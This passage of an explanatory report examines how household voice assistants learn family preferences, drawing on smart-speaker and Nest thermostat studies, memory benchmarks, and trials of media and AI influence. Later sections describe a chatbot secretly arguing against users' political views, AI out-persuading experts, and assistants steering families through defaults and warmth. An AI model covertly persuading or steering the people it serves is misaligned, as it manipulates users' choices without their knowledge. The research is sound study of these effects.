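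Dependence was more common in the American study, where parents in 11 of the 18 families acknowledged it. One father had bought the speaker to play music, then added connected devices including a fan, lights and a security system. He told Garg and Sengupta that he could not imagine managing them all without voice commands.

### Neglect and return

Families also go for long periods without using their speakers. In the American study, the average family had 15 weeks in which nobody used the device. Some were on holiday or had visitors, while others had lost interest or were worried about privacy. One family stopped in the fifth week and did not start again until after the thirtieth. The mother said they had unplugged the speaker because they doubted it was useful and disliked the idea of it always listening. By the time of the interview, she said, they were "hooked". A developer who measured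 preference by continued use would have judged this family uninterested at one point and devoted at another, and would not have learned about its privacy worries.

Others forget to use the speaker. Sylvain, one of the Montréal users, said that if he wanted to know the population of Serbia, he would nearly always look it up on his phone because he forgot the speaker was there. Myriam wanted to dictate her shopping lists but usually wrote them down instead.

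A larger survey suggests that light use is common. For *The Google family home*, Wald, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 370 Dutch parents in 2024. All had a child aged three to eight and had owned a Google Assistant speaker for at least six months. The largest group, 31%, used it infrequently. Only 8% were heavy users, with both parents and children using it for everything from music to communication. Parents estimated their children's use as well as their own, so the figures for children are less certain. Parents with more trust in technology were more likely to be in the heaviest-use group, but the researchers note that good experiences with the speaker may have produced that trust.

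Letizia, a mother in Milan, hid her Echo in a drawer. She and her five-year-old son had been fighting over which songs to play, and she disliked that he gave the device orders and then began ordering her about too. Her son also complained about the Echo, mainly that it played the wrong songs, and said he had wanted to flush it down the toilet. With the speaker in the drawer, its log would record no requests from either of them, although both still wanted to listen to music.

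### How adults and children differ

Adults in the American families mostly used their speakers to play music and control other devices. Children played games, listened to music and asked factual questions, but they also talked to the speaker just for conversation, saying things such as "I want to play with you" and "I miss you Google".

Children aged five to seven generally treated the device as a person. One five-year-old boy said that Google Home preferred blue to red and liked apples, as he did, and thought it missed him when he was out. Older children were more likely to test it, and some called it "a really stupid machine" when it failed. A 15-year-old girl used it to set a ten-minute alarm to avoid spending too long on tangents while studying.

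These beliefs don't always show in what children say to the device. One six-year-old stopped making affectionate remarks to the speaker and asking it personal questions, but in the interview she still treated it as a person. Someone reading only the log might have concluded that she had outgrown the idea. The evidence on age is limited, though, because Garg and Sengupta had data on only 12 children in the younger group, and five of these were eight or older by the time of the study. They also cite an earlier diary study in which most participants, including children, did not personify the device.

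Children's habits changed more than their parents' did. For the first year, one six-year-old girl mainly played games and chatted, then moved on to music and controlling other devices. Her 13-year-old brother went from games to alarms, weather reports and music. According to the researchers, children generally found these new uses without being led by parents or siblings. But the study had no comparison group of similar children without a speaker, so it can't separate the speaker's effects from those of growing up.

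Garg and Sengupta found no sign that parents personified the device, but some of the Milan parents did, usually when it had failed them. Alice, whose commands often went wrong, said Alexa probably hated her, and another mother called Alexa a maid who didn't understand. These remarks sound more like jokes than beliefs, which may explain the difference between the two studies. Children and adults in Milan also gave the devices a gender and drew conclusions from it. Carlotta, aged seven, thought her father had chosen Google because it was male and knew more.

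Parents sometimes took advantage of a child's attachment to the speaker. Google Home had a "repeat after me" command until the end of 2018, and parents in five American families used it to deliver instructions in the device's voice. One father said that his child gladly tidied up because a "best friend" had asked, but that he felt guilty and worried about bringing technology into their relationship. A log would record only an adult's command and the speaker's response, not the aim of changing what a child was willing to do. In a related study of smart speakers and family life, Beneteau, Boone and colleagues describe "augmenting parenting" as one of three ways the devices influenced the family, along with encouraging communication and disrupting people's access to the speaker.

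Twelve of the children did not know that Google stored their commands until the researchers told them, and they were uneasy about it.

### What changes with language models

The difficulties with wording should become much less common. One American boy asked a smart speaker about George Washington and wanted to hear the name of his birthplace again, but had to repeat the whole question because the speaker had not retained it. An assistant built on a language model can handle that sort of follow-up. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) studied an adult with Down syndrome who used a commercial voice assistant at home for nine months. It attributes the problems it found to limits in the system's design rather than the participant's abilities, and predicts that language models will help with several of them, though the study did not test this.

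Fieldwork with the newer systems is still at an early stage. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot, based on generative AI, that spent eight days with each of ten children and tried to teach them four words. Eight days is about as long as Christophe's frenzy of questions lasted, so the study says little about settled habits. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) reports interviews with parents and children about the AI they already used. A 15-year-old boy said that talking to ChatGPT "feels like I'm really talking to a friend". He was well past the age at which the American children treated Google Home as a person, and he may have enjoyed the friendly feel of the conversation without believing that somebody was there.

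Zubatiy and colleagues have begun putting Echo Dots in the apartments of older people who live independently in an assisted living community. They have added a language model assistant called Robin, which starts a conversation twice a day at times the resident has chosen. It may mention the weather, a reminder or an activity in the building. Some conversations last more than five minutes and include dozens of turns. Residents' expectations have also risen. A former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a study guide brand.

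Robin also makes silence harder to interpret. A resident who says nothing after the morning reminder may have heard everything she needed, or she may have been in another room and missed it. In either case, no interaction is recorded. During one set-up session, a participant asked whether she would have to do anything or whether it would "just work". The best result for her might be one that the researchers' older measures would have counted as no use.

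Several of the older findings are likely to carry over because they do not depend on how well a speaker recognises commands. People will still forget what an assistant can do, argue over a shared device and arrange other purchases around it. They may also keep limiting what they ask for after the faults that led them to do so are fixed, because a parent who gave up on recipes years ago has no particular reason to try again after an upgrade. The rise in recipe requests on Alexa+ may include some people who did try again, but it leaves out those who stopped asking for good.

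## How an assistant forms its picture of a family

An assistant builds its user model from the requests a family still makes. Turning a request into a stored preference takes several steps, most of which involve some guesswork. These steps are fairly easy to follow in tests of AI agents with memory and in an older product, the learning thermostat.

### From a request to a memory

Suppose the invented family's teenager has a friend over on Thursday and says, "Order Thai tonight." The assistant first works out who is speaking, for example by comparing the voice with profiles that family members have set up. If the friend, who has no profile, had placed the order, the assistant might have credited it to the account holder, the family member with the most similar voice, or nobody, depending on its design. Even a correct match identifies only the speaker, though the whole family may have argued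 about dinner before sending the teenager to order it.

The assistant then logs the request, perhaps as a transcript with the time and the items ordered. This record omits the argument, the six-year-old's objections, and the fact that the friend loves Thai food.

Next, the assistant extracts a fact it can use again. The order shows that somebody wanted Thai food on Thursday. It would be more useful to know that the teenager likes Thai food, or that the family orders in on Thursdays, but a single order is weak evidence for either. Sometimes people state the general rule themselves, as in Amazon's example of a customer telling Alexa+ to "always put a 30-minute buffer before yoga class". But in another of Amazon's examples, someone says "I'm chilly" and Alexa+ turns up the heating. That is sensible in the moment, but the remark doesn't show whether the speaker wants a warmer house every evening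 or whether anyone else in the room is cold.

These guesses can build on each other. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) points out that an assistant's replies contain its inferences about the user and stay in the conversation, where later inferences draw on them. The assistant may come to rely more on its own earlier reasoning and less on what the person has just said. In the paper's main example, a tired worker keeps refusing to write a report, and the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. The example is invented and the paper has no data, so it describes how this could happen but does not establish how often it does.

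Finally, the assistant writes the fact to memory. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The benchmark, or standard test, has AI agents run errands such as ordering food and booking travel for simulated users over a long series of tasks. In the first method, a language model reads its current summary of the user and the latest records, then writes a new summary to replace the old one. The model is instructed to keep what is still valid, update what the new records contradict and add anything new. The summary is limited to about 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

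The instructions suggest headings such as food, spending and meal times, but they don't require any record of how a preference came about. A few rewrites might reduce the invented family's whole autumn to "prefers delivery on weekdays", with no mention that the assistant had suggested delivery first every evening.

The second method keeps the original records and cuts them into chunks of 512 tokens. Software converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the agent can search for it later. This method loses less information when it stores records but makes the right memory harder to find.

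### Using the memory and reading the reaction

For each new request, the second kind of memory returns the most similar chunks, up to eight. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated user who asks for a Cantonese sweet soup. She likes durian and orders only from shops rated at least 4.3. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. The agent with a written summary saw both preferences and chose the first shop. The agent that searched its records found her liking for durian but missed her rating rule, because the rule doesn't resemble a request for soup, and it ordered from the second shop. The closest match it found was a spicy Sichuan meal from years before she gave up spicy food.

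A family's most important preferences may be hard to find in the same way. If a parent mentioned the six-year-old's nut allergy once, in a conversation about a school trip, a search prompted by "order Thai" could easily miss it.

Even an agent that knows a user's preferences may not act on them. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents each user's true preferences, DeepSeek's models averaged only 52.7 out of 100. The agents often picked highly rated or popular items over ones that suited the user. They were also poor at noticing when they needed to ask. For example, one simulated user drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and requests a coffee for a meeting without giving the time. On tasks like this, Anthropic's Claude models averaged 27.4, compared with 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks.

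The last step is to interpret the reaction. If nobody complains about the Thai food, the assistant is likely to record the order as a success, even if the parents were only being polite in front of the friend. Thai food then becomes a slightly stronger candidate next Thursday.

### A thermostat that learned from its dial

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Owners set the temperature with a dial or an app. After about a week, the Nest turned these adjustments into a schedule, which it kept revising. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households in 2012. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks.

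One man was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down. The Nest recorded the new setting but not the reason for it, and learned the change as a daily habit. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said.

Nine participants found that the Nest learned their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight thought the learning worked badly. Several people changed their own behaviour to manage it. One erased his first schedule, which was "all over the map", and then made no more than about three adjustments a day. His new schedule was therefore based on the temperatures he thought worth entering, which may not have been all the ones he wanted. Another man was working at home when the Nest registered the house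 as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He switched off the feature responsible, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him.

A learning thermostat can adapt so quickly that it picks up a guest's wishes, or so slowly that it misses lasting changes. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the manufacturer's paper on its redesigned learning software, gives the example of a customer who had liked 72°F in the morning but began repeatedly turning the dial to 69°F. The older software would have missed this change. The learning rate, or how far each round of use moves the user model, has to balance these two errors.

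The redesigned software also counted a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction. That is often reasonable, but people put up with a lot of discomfort before they adjust a thermostat. One woman in Yang and Newman's study had worn a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, because her previous thermostat was so confusing. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes another woman who forgot to turn her manual thermostat back up from 64°F to 70°F. She noticed only after her husband came home and remarked on the cold two days in a row. Software that counted the lack of adjustments as satisfaction would have recorded 64°F as the couple's preference.

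Yang and colleagues also returned to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation and interviewed 15 people. Many could not remember when they had last checked their schedule. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what their Nest was doing. One Nest had been cooling an empty house at weekends, and another had no schedule.

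Most people in the follow-up had come to trust the Nest or forgotten about it. "I just have faith in it," said one, who had not checked for about a year. Some households may instead override the thermostat, eventually give up, and leave behind a schedule that seems to show they are comfortable. The man whose daughter had visited did say he felt he had lost control, and such resignation could be more common than the follow-up suggests, because frustrated owners may have been less willing to be interviewed again. Still, the study is better evidence that inattention can be mistaken for comfort than that resignation can.

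The thermostat could also initiate schedule changes. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports a trial of a feature that gradually made heating schedules more economical over two to three weeks, with the largest changes at night. Of the 368 thermostats that completed the trial, 262 had owners who made no adjustments while the feature was changing a setting. The average scheduled temperature on those thermostats fell by 1.74°F. It fell by 0.97°F on the other 106, where someone did make an adjustment.

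In a survey afterwards, 80% of the 183 people who replied said they had kept the new schedule, and only 9% found it less comfortable. The owners had agreed to take part, and many were probably glad to save energy. But most of the homes ended up with temperatures that the software had proposed and nobody had corrected. If the thermostat treated the lack of corrections as a sign of satisfaction, it would record its own proposals as the family's preferences.

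### One home's memory and the shared model

Each Nest schedule belonged to one home, but the same software produced them all, and Nest Labs redesigned that software using data from homes in the United States, Canada and Britain. Household assistants also change at these two levels. When an assistant notes that the teenager likes Thai food, it changes the memory of one home. When a developer retrains the underlying model on records from many homes, the assistant's behaviour can change for everyone, including families whose records the developer never used. The Alexa method that learned from rephrasings worked at this shared level.

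A family may be able to find and delete a false memory from its assistant, but that will not undo any training that has already used the same records. Memory and training are also vulnerable to different errors. A visiting daughter can distort an assistant's picture of one home's schedule for months, but she barely affects an average over a million homes. Averaging does not remove an influence that pushes every home in the same direction. If every assistant suggests delivery first, the combined records will show families everywhere accepting delivery, and collecting more records will only make the developer more confident that families prefer it.

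Nest Labs recognised a version of this problem. To compare its old and new software in simulation, it used records from homes where people had switched off schedule learning soon after installation. The company explained that temperature changes in these homes better indicated what people preferred, because people in other homes were partly responding to the schedule the Nest had already learned. This was a sensible precaution, though people who switch off automatic learning may differ from those who leave it on.

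The company also ran a six-week trial in which all the participants believed they were getting new software, but half kept the old version. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. A better schedule is a more likely explanation than inattention, since both groups had the same six weeks in which to lose interest. Participants' opinions support this only modestly. Of the people who received the new software, 46% preferred it, but 36% of those who had kept the old version also preferred what they believed was the new one.

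### Whose wishes are recorded

The Nest thermostat learned from changes to its dial but could not identify who had made them. One father thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low, so he entered the schedule by hand to prevent the Nest from learning from them. The schedule for the whole house was therefore based on one person's judgement.

Researchers have studied this imbalance in other shared smart homes. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examines how people interact in homes with several users. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "pilot" users, who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger" users, who do not. Its online survey and further research with users found that smart homes tend to reflect the values of whoever sets them up. A passenger may use the lights and heating every day without having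 chosen how they work.

Shared devices can also strengthen or strain relationships. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) studied both possibilities through 13 interviews with people in shared US households and a survey of 508 people. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner built a prototype for sharing control and tested it for a month in seven Seattle-area homes.

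Research can have the same bias as the devices. Of the 19 people in Yang and Newman's study of the Nest thermostat who were mainly in charge of the device, 18 were men, and in 15 households the researchers interviewed nobody else. They had tried to recruit more women but struggled to find any who had initiated the purchase. Most of the study's evidence about living with a Nest therefore comes from the household member who wanted it.

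The account holder of a voice assistant usually decides what it may remember and which services it can use. The person who talks most supplies most of its evidence about the family. The assistant may learn about a child mainly through an adult's requests, and it may record a guest as somebody else. People who say little, or who ask another family member to speak for them, have the least influence.

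### Sixty requests out of a hundred

Suppose the invented family makes 100 music requests to its kitchen speaker in a month. The teenager makes 60, all for rap. The parents ask only for jazz, one 25 times and the other 12. The six-year-old makes the remaining three requests, all for film songs.

| Music | Who wants it | Requests | Share of requests | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rap | Teenager | 60 | 60% | 25% |
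| Jazz | Both parents | 37 | 37% | 50% |
| Film songs | Six-year-old | 3 | 3% | 25% |

If one member of a family of four makes all the requests for rap, and these are 60% of the family's music requests, an assistant that counts requests will conclude that the family likes rap. If it then plays rap whenever somebody just says "play some music", all the music it chooses for the family will be rap.

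Those choices can then feed back into the count. Suppose the family makes the same 100 requests the next month, and the parents add 20 vague ones while they cook. The assistant answers all 20 with rap, and the parents are too busy to object. If it logs each as a successful rap request, rap now accounts for 80 out of 120 requests, or 67%, though nobody's tastes have changed.

Separate profiles would help, but only if the assistant identifies people correctly. If it mistakes six of the teenager's 60 requests for the first parent's, that parent's profile will contain 31 requests, of which 19% are for rap.

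Giving each person equal weight isn't always fair either. The parents may hardly care what is playing, while the teenager cares a great deal. With food, one person's peanut allergy should override everyone else's taste for satay, however often they ask for it. A family deals with such differences by talking about them, and may settle on an arrangement that no method of counting requests would produce, such as letting the teenager choose on Fridays.

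### Tracking drift without causing it

VitaBench 2.0 tests whether agents can keep up with changing preferences, which Chen and colleagues call preference drift. It has 56 simulated users and 819 tasks. Each user has about 41 preferences on average and goes through about 48 changes, most of them additions. Some preferences disappear, for example when a pregnancy ends, and others change, as when a user who liked fruit tea starts to prefer watermelon flavour.

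The best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50 out of 1 when it could read a user's full history, 0.45 when it had a written summary instead, and 0.43 when it had searchable records. Across the models, performance generally declined over a user's series of tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to early memory errors that carry over into later ones. The scores date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, errors that accumulate are a concern for an assistant that a family keeps for years.

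The benchmark never treats the agent as a cause of drift. Human annotators chose the preferences and how they would change, and the researchers used a language model to write histories that fit. An agent's recommendations in one task have no effect on the user's preferences in the next. An agent that steered everyone towards delivery might lose marks for unsuitable orders, but the simulated users would not grow fonder of delivery. Chen and colleagues mention possible influence on users only in their broader impacts statement, which warns that better personalisation could be misused to manipulate people.

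This design makes the agents' scores easier to compare, because agents that changed their users in different ways would face different tests. For similar reasons, the program that plays the user has no access to the user's preferences. It gives vague answers such as "whatever" when an agent asks about them, and accepts any suggestion that meets the explicit terms of the request. A "yes" is therefore no evidence that the suggestion suits the user's tastes. This does no harm in the benchmark, because a separate evaluator checks the order against a list of requirements. A household assistant has no such list and would have to learn from the "yes".

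VitaBench also gives each memory a single user. About 20% of the recorded behaviour is deliberate noise, including orders users place for other people. Ignoring these orders makes sense for someone who lives alone, but when a parent orders pasta for a six-year-old, that order may be the only evidence of what the child wants.

One of the benchmark's own examples could easily be a case of the assistant influencing the user. The user who likes fruit tea remarks that the drinks have been tasting sweeter lately and that only watermelon is still refreshing. The assistant asks whether it should prioritise watermelon from now on, and the user agrees. The next day, the user asks for a fruit tea without naming a flavour, the assistant offers only watermelon, and the user accepts. The benchmark records this as a change in the user's preferences that came entirely from what the user said. The user did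 mention watermelon first, but the assistant proposed making it a rule.

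## Measured effects of home media and AI on what people want

The user who came to prefer watermelon tea might have done so without the assistant. To call such a change an induced shift, researchers have to show that it would not have happened otherwise, which requires a comparison group that the interview studies lacked. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the technology, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. They can also use a natural experiment, where a technology reached some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

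The studies also measure different outcomes. Some record beliefs or opinions, such as whether a policy is a good idea, and others record behaviour, such as minutes spent on a phone. A few come closer to measuring preferences by asking people what they want or what they would pay for it. Behaviour can change while preferences stay the same, as with the invented family's deliveries.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

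Brazil's Rede Globo television network began broadcasting in 1965 and spread across the country. Its evening soap operas, or novelas, drew tens of millions of viewers, and the families in them were much smaller than real ones. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea examined 115 novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazil's fertility rate was about six children per woman in 1960 and still nearly three in 1991.

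The researchers used the location and range of Globo's transmitters to work out when each of 3,475 areas first received the signal. They then used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare births before and after it arrived, with areas still out of range as the comparison group. According to the final version of the paper (2012), quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist in *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. That is about five fewer births a year per 1,000 women, similar to the difference associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. The blog attributes about 7% of the national fall in fertility to Globo.

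Globo did not expand at random, so it might have reached areas where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues checked for this and found that births fell only after the signal arrived. Governments had also granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the choice of areas was less likely to be linked to local birth rates.

Two findings suggest that the content of the novelas mattered, not just exposure to television. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on fertility. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

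The study measured behaviour, and the census contained no questions about attitudes. The effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and insignificant among those under 25, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. They may have come to want fewer children, or they may already have wanted to stop and found it easier to say so once small families looked normal. The study also had data only on where people could receive Globo, not on who watched it, so the effect on regular viewers may have been larger than the average effect.

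### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007; final version 2009) examined attitudes using a survey of women in 2,700 Indian households, who were interviewed in 2001, 2002 and 2003. During that time, 21 of the survey's 180 communities got cable television. Jensen and Oster compared changes in women's answers there with changes in places where access to cable had stayed the same.

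After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more freedom to go out and take part in household decisions. Within two years, the gap between rural and urban areas on these measures had shrunk by 45% to 70%. The change was about as large as the difference associated with five years of education, although the average village had received cable only six or seven months before the interviewers returned.

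The question about sons directly measures a stated preference, which makes this study especially relevant. But Jensen and Oster acknowledge that people may have learned from television what an educated interviewer would like to hear. They point out that girls' school enrolment also rose and births fell, and that both are harder to misreport. These changes make it more likely that something real had changed, though they can't confirm each attitude separately.

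The local entrepreneurs who brought cable to these villages favoured richer and more densely populated ones, which might have been modernising anyway. However, changes in attitudes between the first two surveys did not predict which villages would get cable before the third. The estimate still deserves less confidence than the Brazilian one because it is based on 21 communities.

No one can find the effect of ten years by multiplying a six-month effect. Jensen and Oster cite research from Brazil, including work by the anthropologist Conrad Kottak, which suggests that television has the most influence in the first years after it arrives, while people are still watching it intently.

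Both studies found that television changed important parts of people's lives, even though it did not address viewers individually. Many of the women in India may well have endorsed the changes, so a change caused by outside influence is not necessarily harmful.

### Habit and self-control on phones

Social media services are closer to a household assistant because they adjust what they show to each user. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a randomised trial in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to separate two causes of heavy use. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use something more than they would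 have chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the comparison group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The payments had weakened the habit, but this effect was fading. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have been under five minutes a day after another six weeks.

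A separate lottery determined who could set daily time limits on the apps. When people reached a limit, the app closed, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. The feature was optional, but 78% of those who had it set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

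Screen time measures behaviour, but the limits also show that many people wanted to spend less time on these apps than they were spending. A developer who inferred preferences from minutes of use would have concluded that they wanted to spend all of that time.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate long-run use. They calculated that without self-control problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a reduction of 31%. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction measured with the limits, because the model accounts for habit, in which each extra minute today leads to more use later. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, so the measured 22 minutes is more reliable.

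Participants correctly expected that being paid to cut down on the apps would leave them using the apps less afterwards. Yet those who knew that payments would start in three weeks hardly cut down in advance, even though they had a reason to weaken the habit early. Their reduction was about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Similarly, the parents in the invented family could realise that delivery is becoming a habit and still say yes tonight.

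In a later policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress that habits aren't harmful in themselves, since people may use something more because they have learned to get more out of it. The effects also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The paid group's wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), a small gain that came mainly from better concentration.

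The volunteers had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so they were not typical of American adults. When the researchers adjusted the results to reflect the national population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. But they had guided people through setting their limits, and they expect that simply offering the feature would have achieved less. The trial did not separate the effect of personalised feeds from that of everything else that keeps people on their phones.

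### One conversation and eight weeks

Most randomised research on AI influence concerns political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same before having one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

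Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people who use chatbots in ordinary life can avoid such conversations.

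The trial is unusually relevant to household assistants because it followed people through weeks of everyday use. But somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy, which would leave few opportunities for covert argument. The result is therefore a good guide to how much covert argument achieves in normal use, but not to the effect of each attempt. An assistant that suggests dinner every afternoon has far more opportunities to influence its user.

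*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found little influence from ordinary use. People's answers moved towards one side when researchers instructed models to argue for it, but the researchers found no effect when the same models only discussed the subject. That estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to count as meaningful.

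Deliberate persuasion can be powerful, however. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In a further study of behaviour, AI was nearly three times as effective as a fundraising firm's canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on what people did and thought.

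Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage over human experts to how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A spoken assistant in a busy kitchen would face similar limits, because few families want to hear a long list of facts about food.

Some of a conversation's effect on opinion lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained.

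### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Attachment to an assistant resembles a preference more than an opinion about economic policy does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated use can create such an attachment. In the study, 2,028 adults representative of the British population talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

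The researchers made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal calculations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, told jokes and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

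At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much more people would enjoy the warmer model a month later.

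Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. People with those versions reported more of it, by about 6 points out of 100. At the end, they were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", because people's desire for the chatbot grew while their enjoyment of it declined.

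The lottery makes it reasonable to attribute the difference in stated interest in future AI companionship to the model's warmth. The trial is therefore fairly direct evidence that an AI system can make people want more of the same kind of system. The difference is modest, though. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so some of the sadness may have been ordinary regret at the end of a pleasant routine.

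The study also measured behaviour by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. That was about twice the rate among people in a parallel trial who had talked to a model only once. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the difference is only suggestive. Within the main trial, people who talked to warmer and colder versions of the model said goodbye at similar rates on average.

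About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group by chance because ratings vary from day to day, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version rather than a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

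Letting the model use earlier conversations did not make people like it more or find it more helpful, though they saw it as slightly more like a friend. This gives some reason to doubt that memory is what makes an assistant influential. But four weeks of chat gives a model much less to remember than years in a family's home, and the model in this trial could not order dinner or turn on the heating.

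### Amazon's 40% figure

Amazon's figure of 40% more per order among users of Alexa for Shopping lacks a comparison group like those in these trials, because customers chose whether to use the assistant (self-selection).

Self-selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose that customers place only $150 and $50 orders, and that the assistant has no effect on what anyone buys, but people consult it often for the large orders and rarely for the small ones.

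| | Orders of $150 | Orders of $50 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 90 | 10 | $140 |
| Without the assistant | 50 | 50 | $100 |

Orders with the assistant are 40% larger on average, though it has not led customers to buy any extra items. With different numbers, the same gap could appear even if the assistant saved its users money by finding cheaper products. Self-selection can also hide an effect. If bargain hunters are especially likely to use the assistant, comparing them with other customers may understate how much it increases their spending.

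Order size is also an imperfect measure of spending, because a customer who combines two $50 orders into one doubles the order size without spending more.

Amazon could find the assistant's real effect on spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing total spending in the two halves. The comparison would have to include people who ignored the offer, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. Even then, a rise in spending would show only that behaviour had changed. People might be finding things they had always wanted, buying whatever the assistant suggested first, or wanting more than they did before.

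### Arguments and defaults

The trial by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence that an assistant's influence in everyday use may be small. Other writers have reached a similar view from different evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in experiments, but argues that the effect should also be visible outside them, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology, and finds no evidence that it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influence in real life may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

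These arguments are about persuasion, which Simon defines as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, but a default gives no reasons. When the family's assistant suggests delivery first, it doesn't claim that delivery is better than cooking, so the parents have nothing to disagree with, and being tired is enough for them to accept. The suggestion also comes every day, whereas a chatbot argues about economic policy only when the subject comes up.

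An argument changes what people think and may then change what they do, whereas a default probably changes what they do first. A change in behaviour can outlast its cause. In the phone trial, three weeks of payments left people using their phones less for at least six weeks after the payments ended. A year of easy deliveries could plausibly leave a family less inclined to cook, even after somebody changes the default setting.

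There are good reasons to doubt that this effect would be large. People eat the dinner they order, so they find out quickly and directly whether they like it, which is rarely true of an economic policy. The effect of the phone payments also shrank steadily once the payments stopped. And the television studies may be a poor guide to defaults, because television showed people ways of life that many of them had never seen, while a family already knows about takeaways. Jensen and Oster found the largest effects in places where attitudes had been furthest from those on the screen.

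In the thermostat trial described earlier, which took place in real homes, most owners kept the lower temperatures that the software set by default. The manufacturer did not test whether they came to want a cooler house or simply didn't get round to changing the setting. To test that, it would have to remove the default and see what temperatures people chose.

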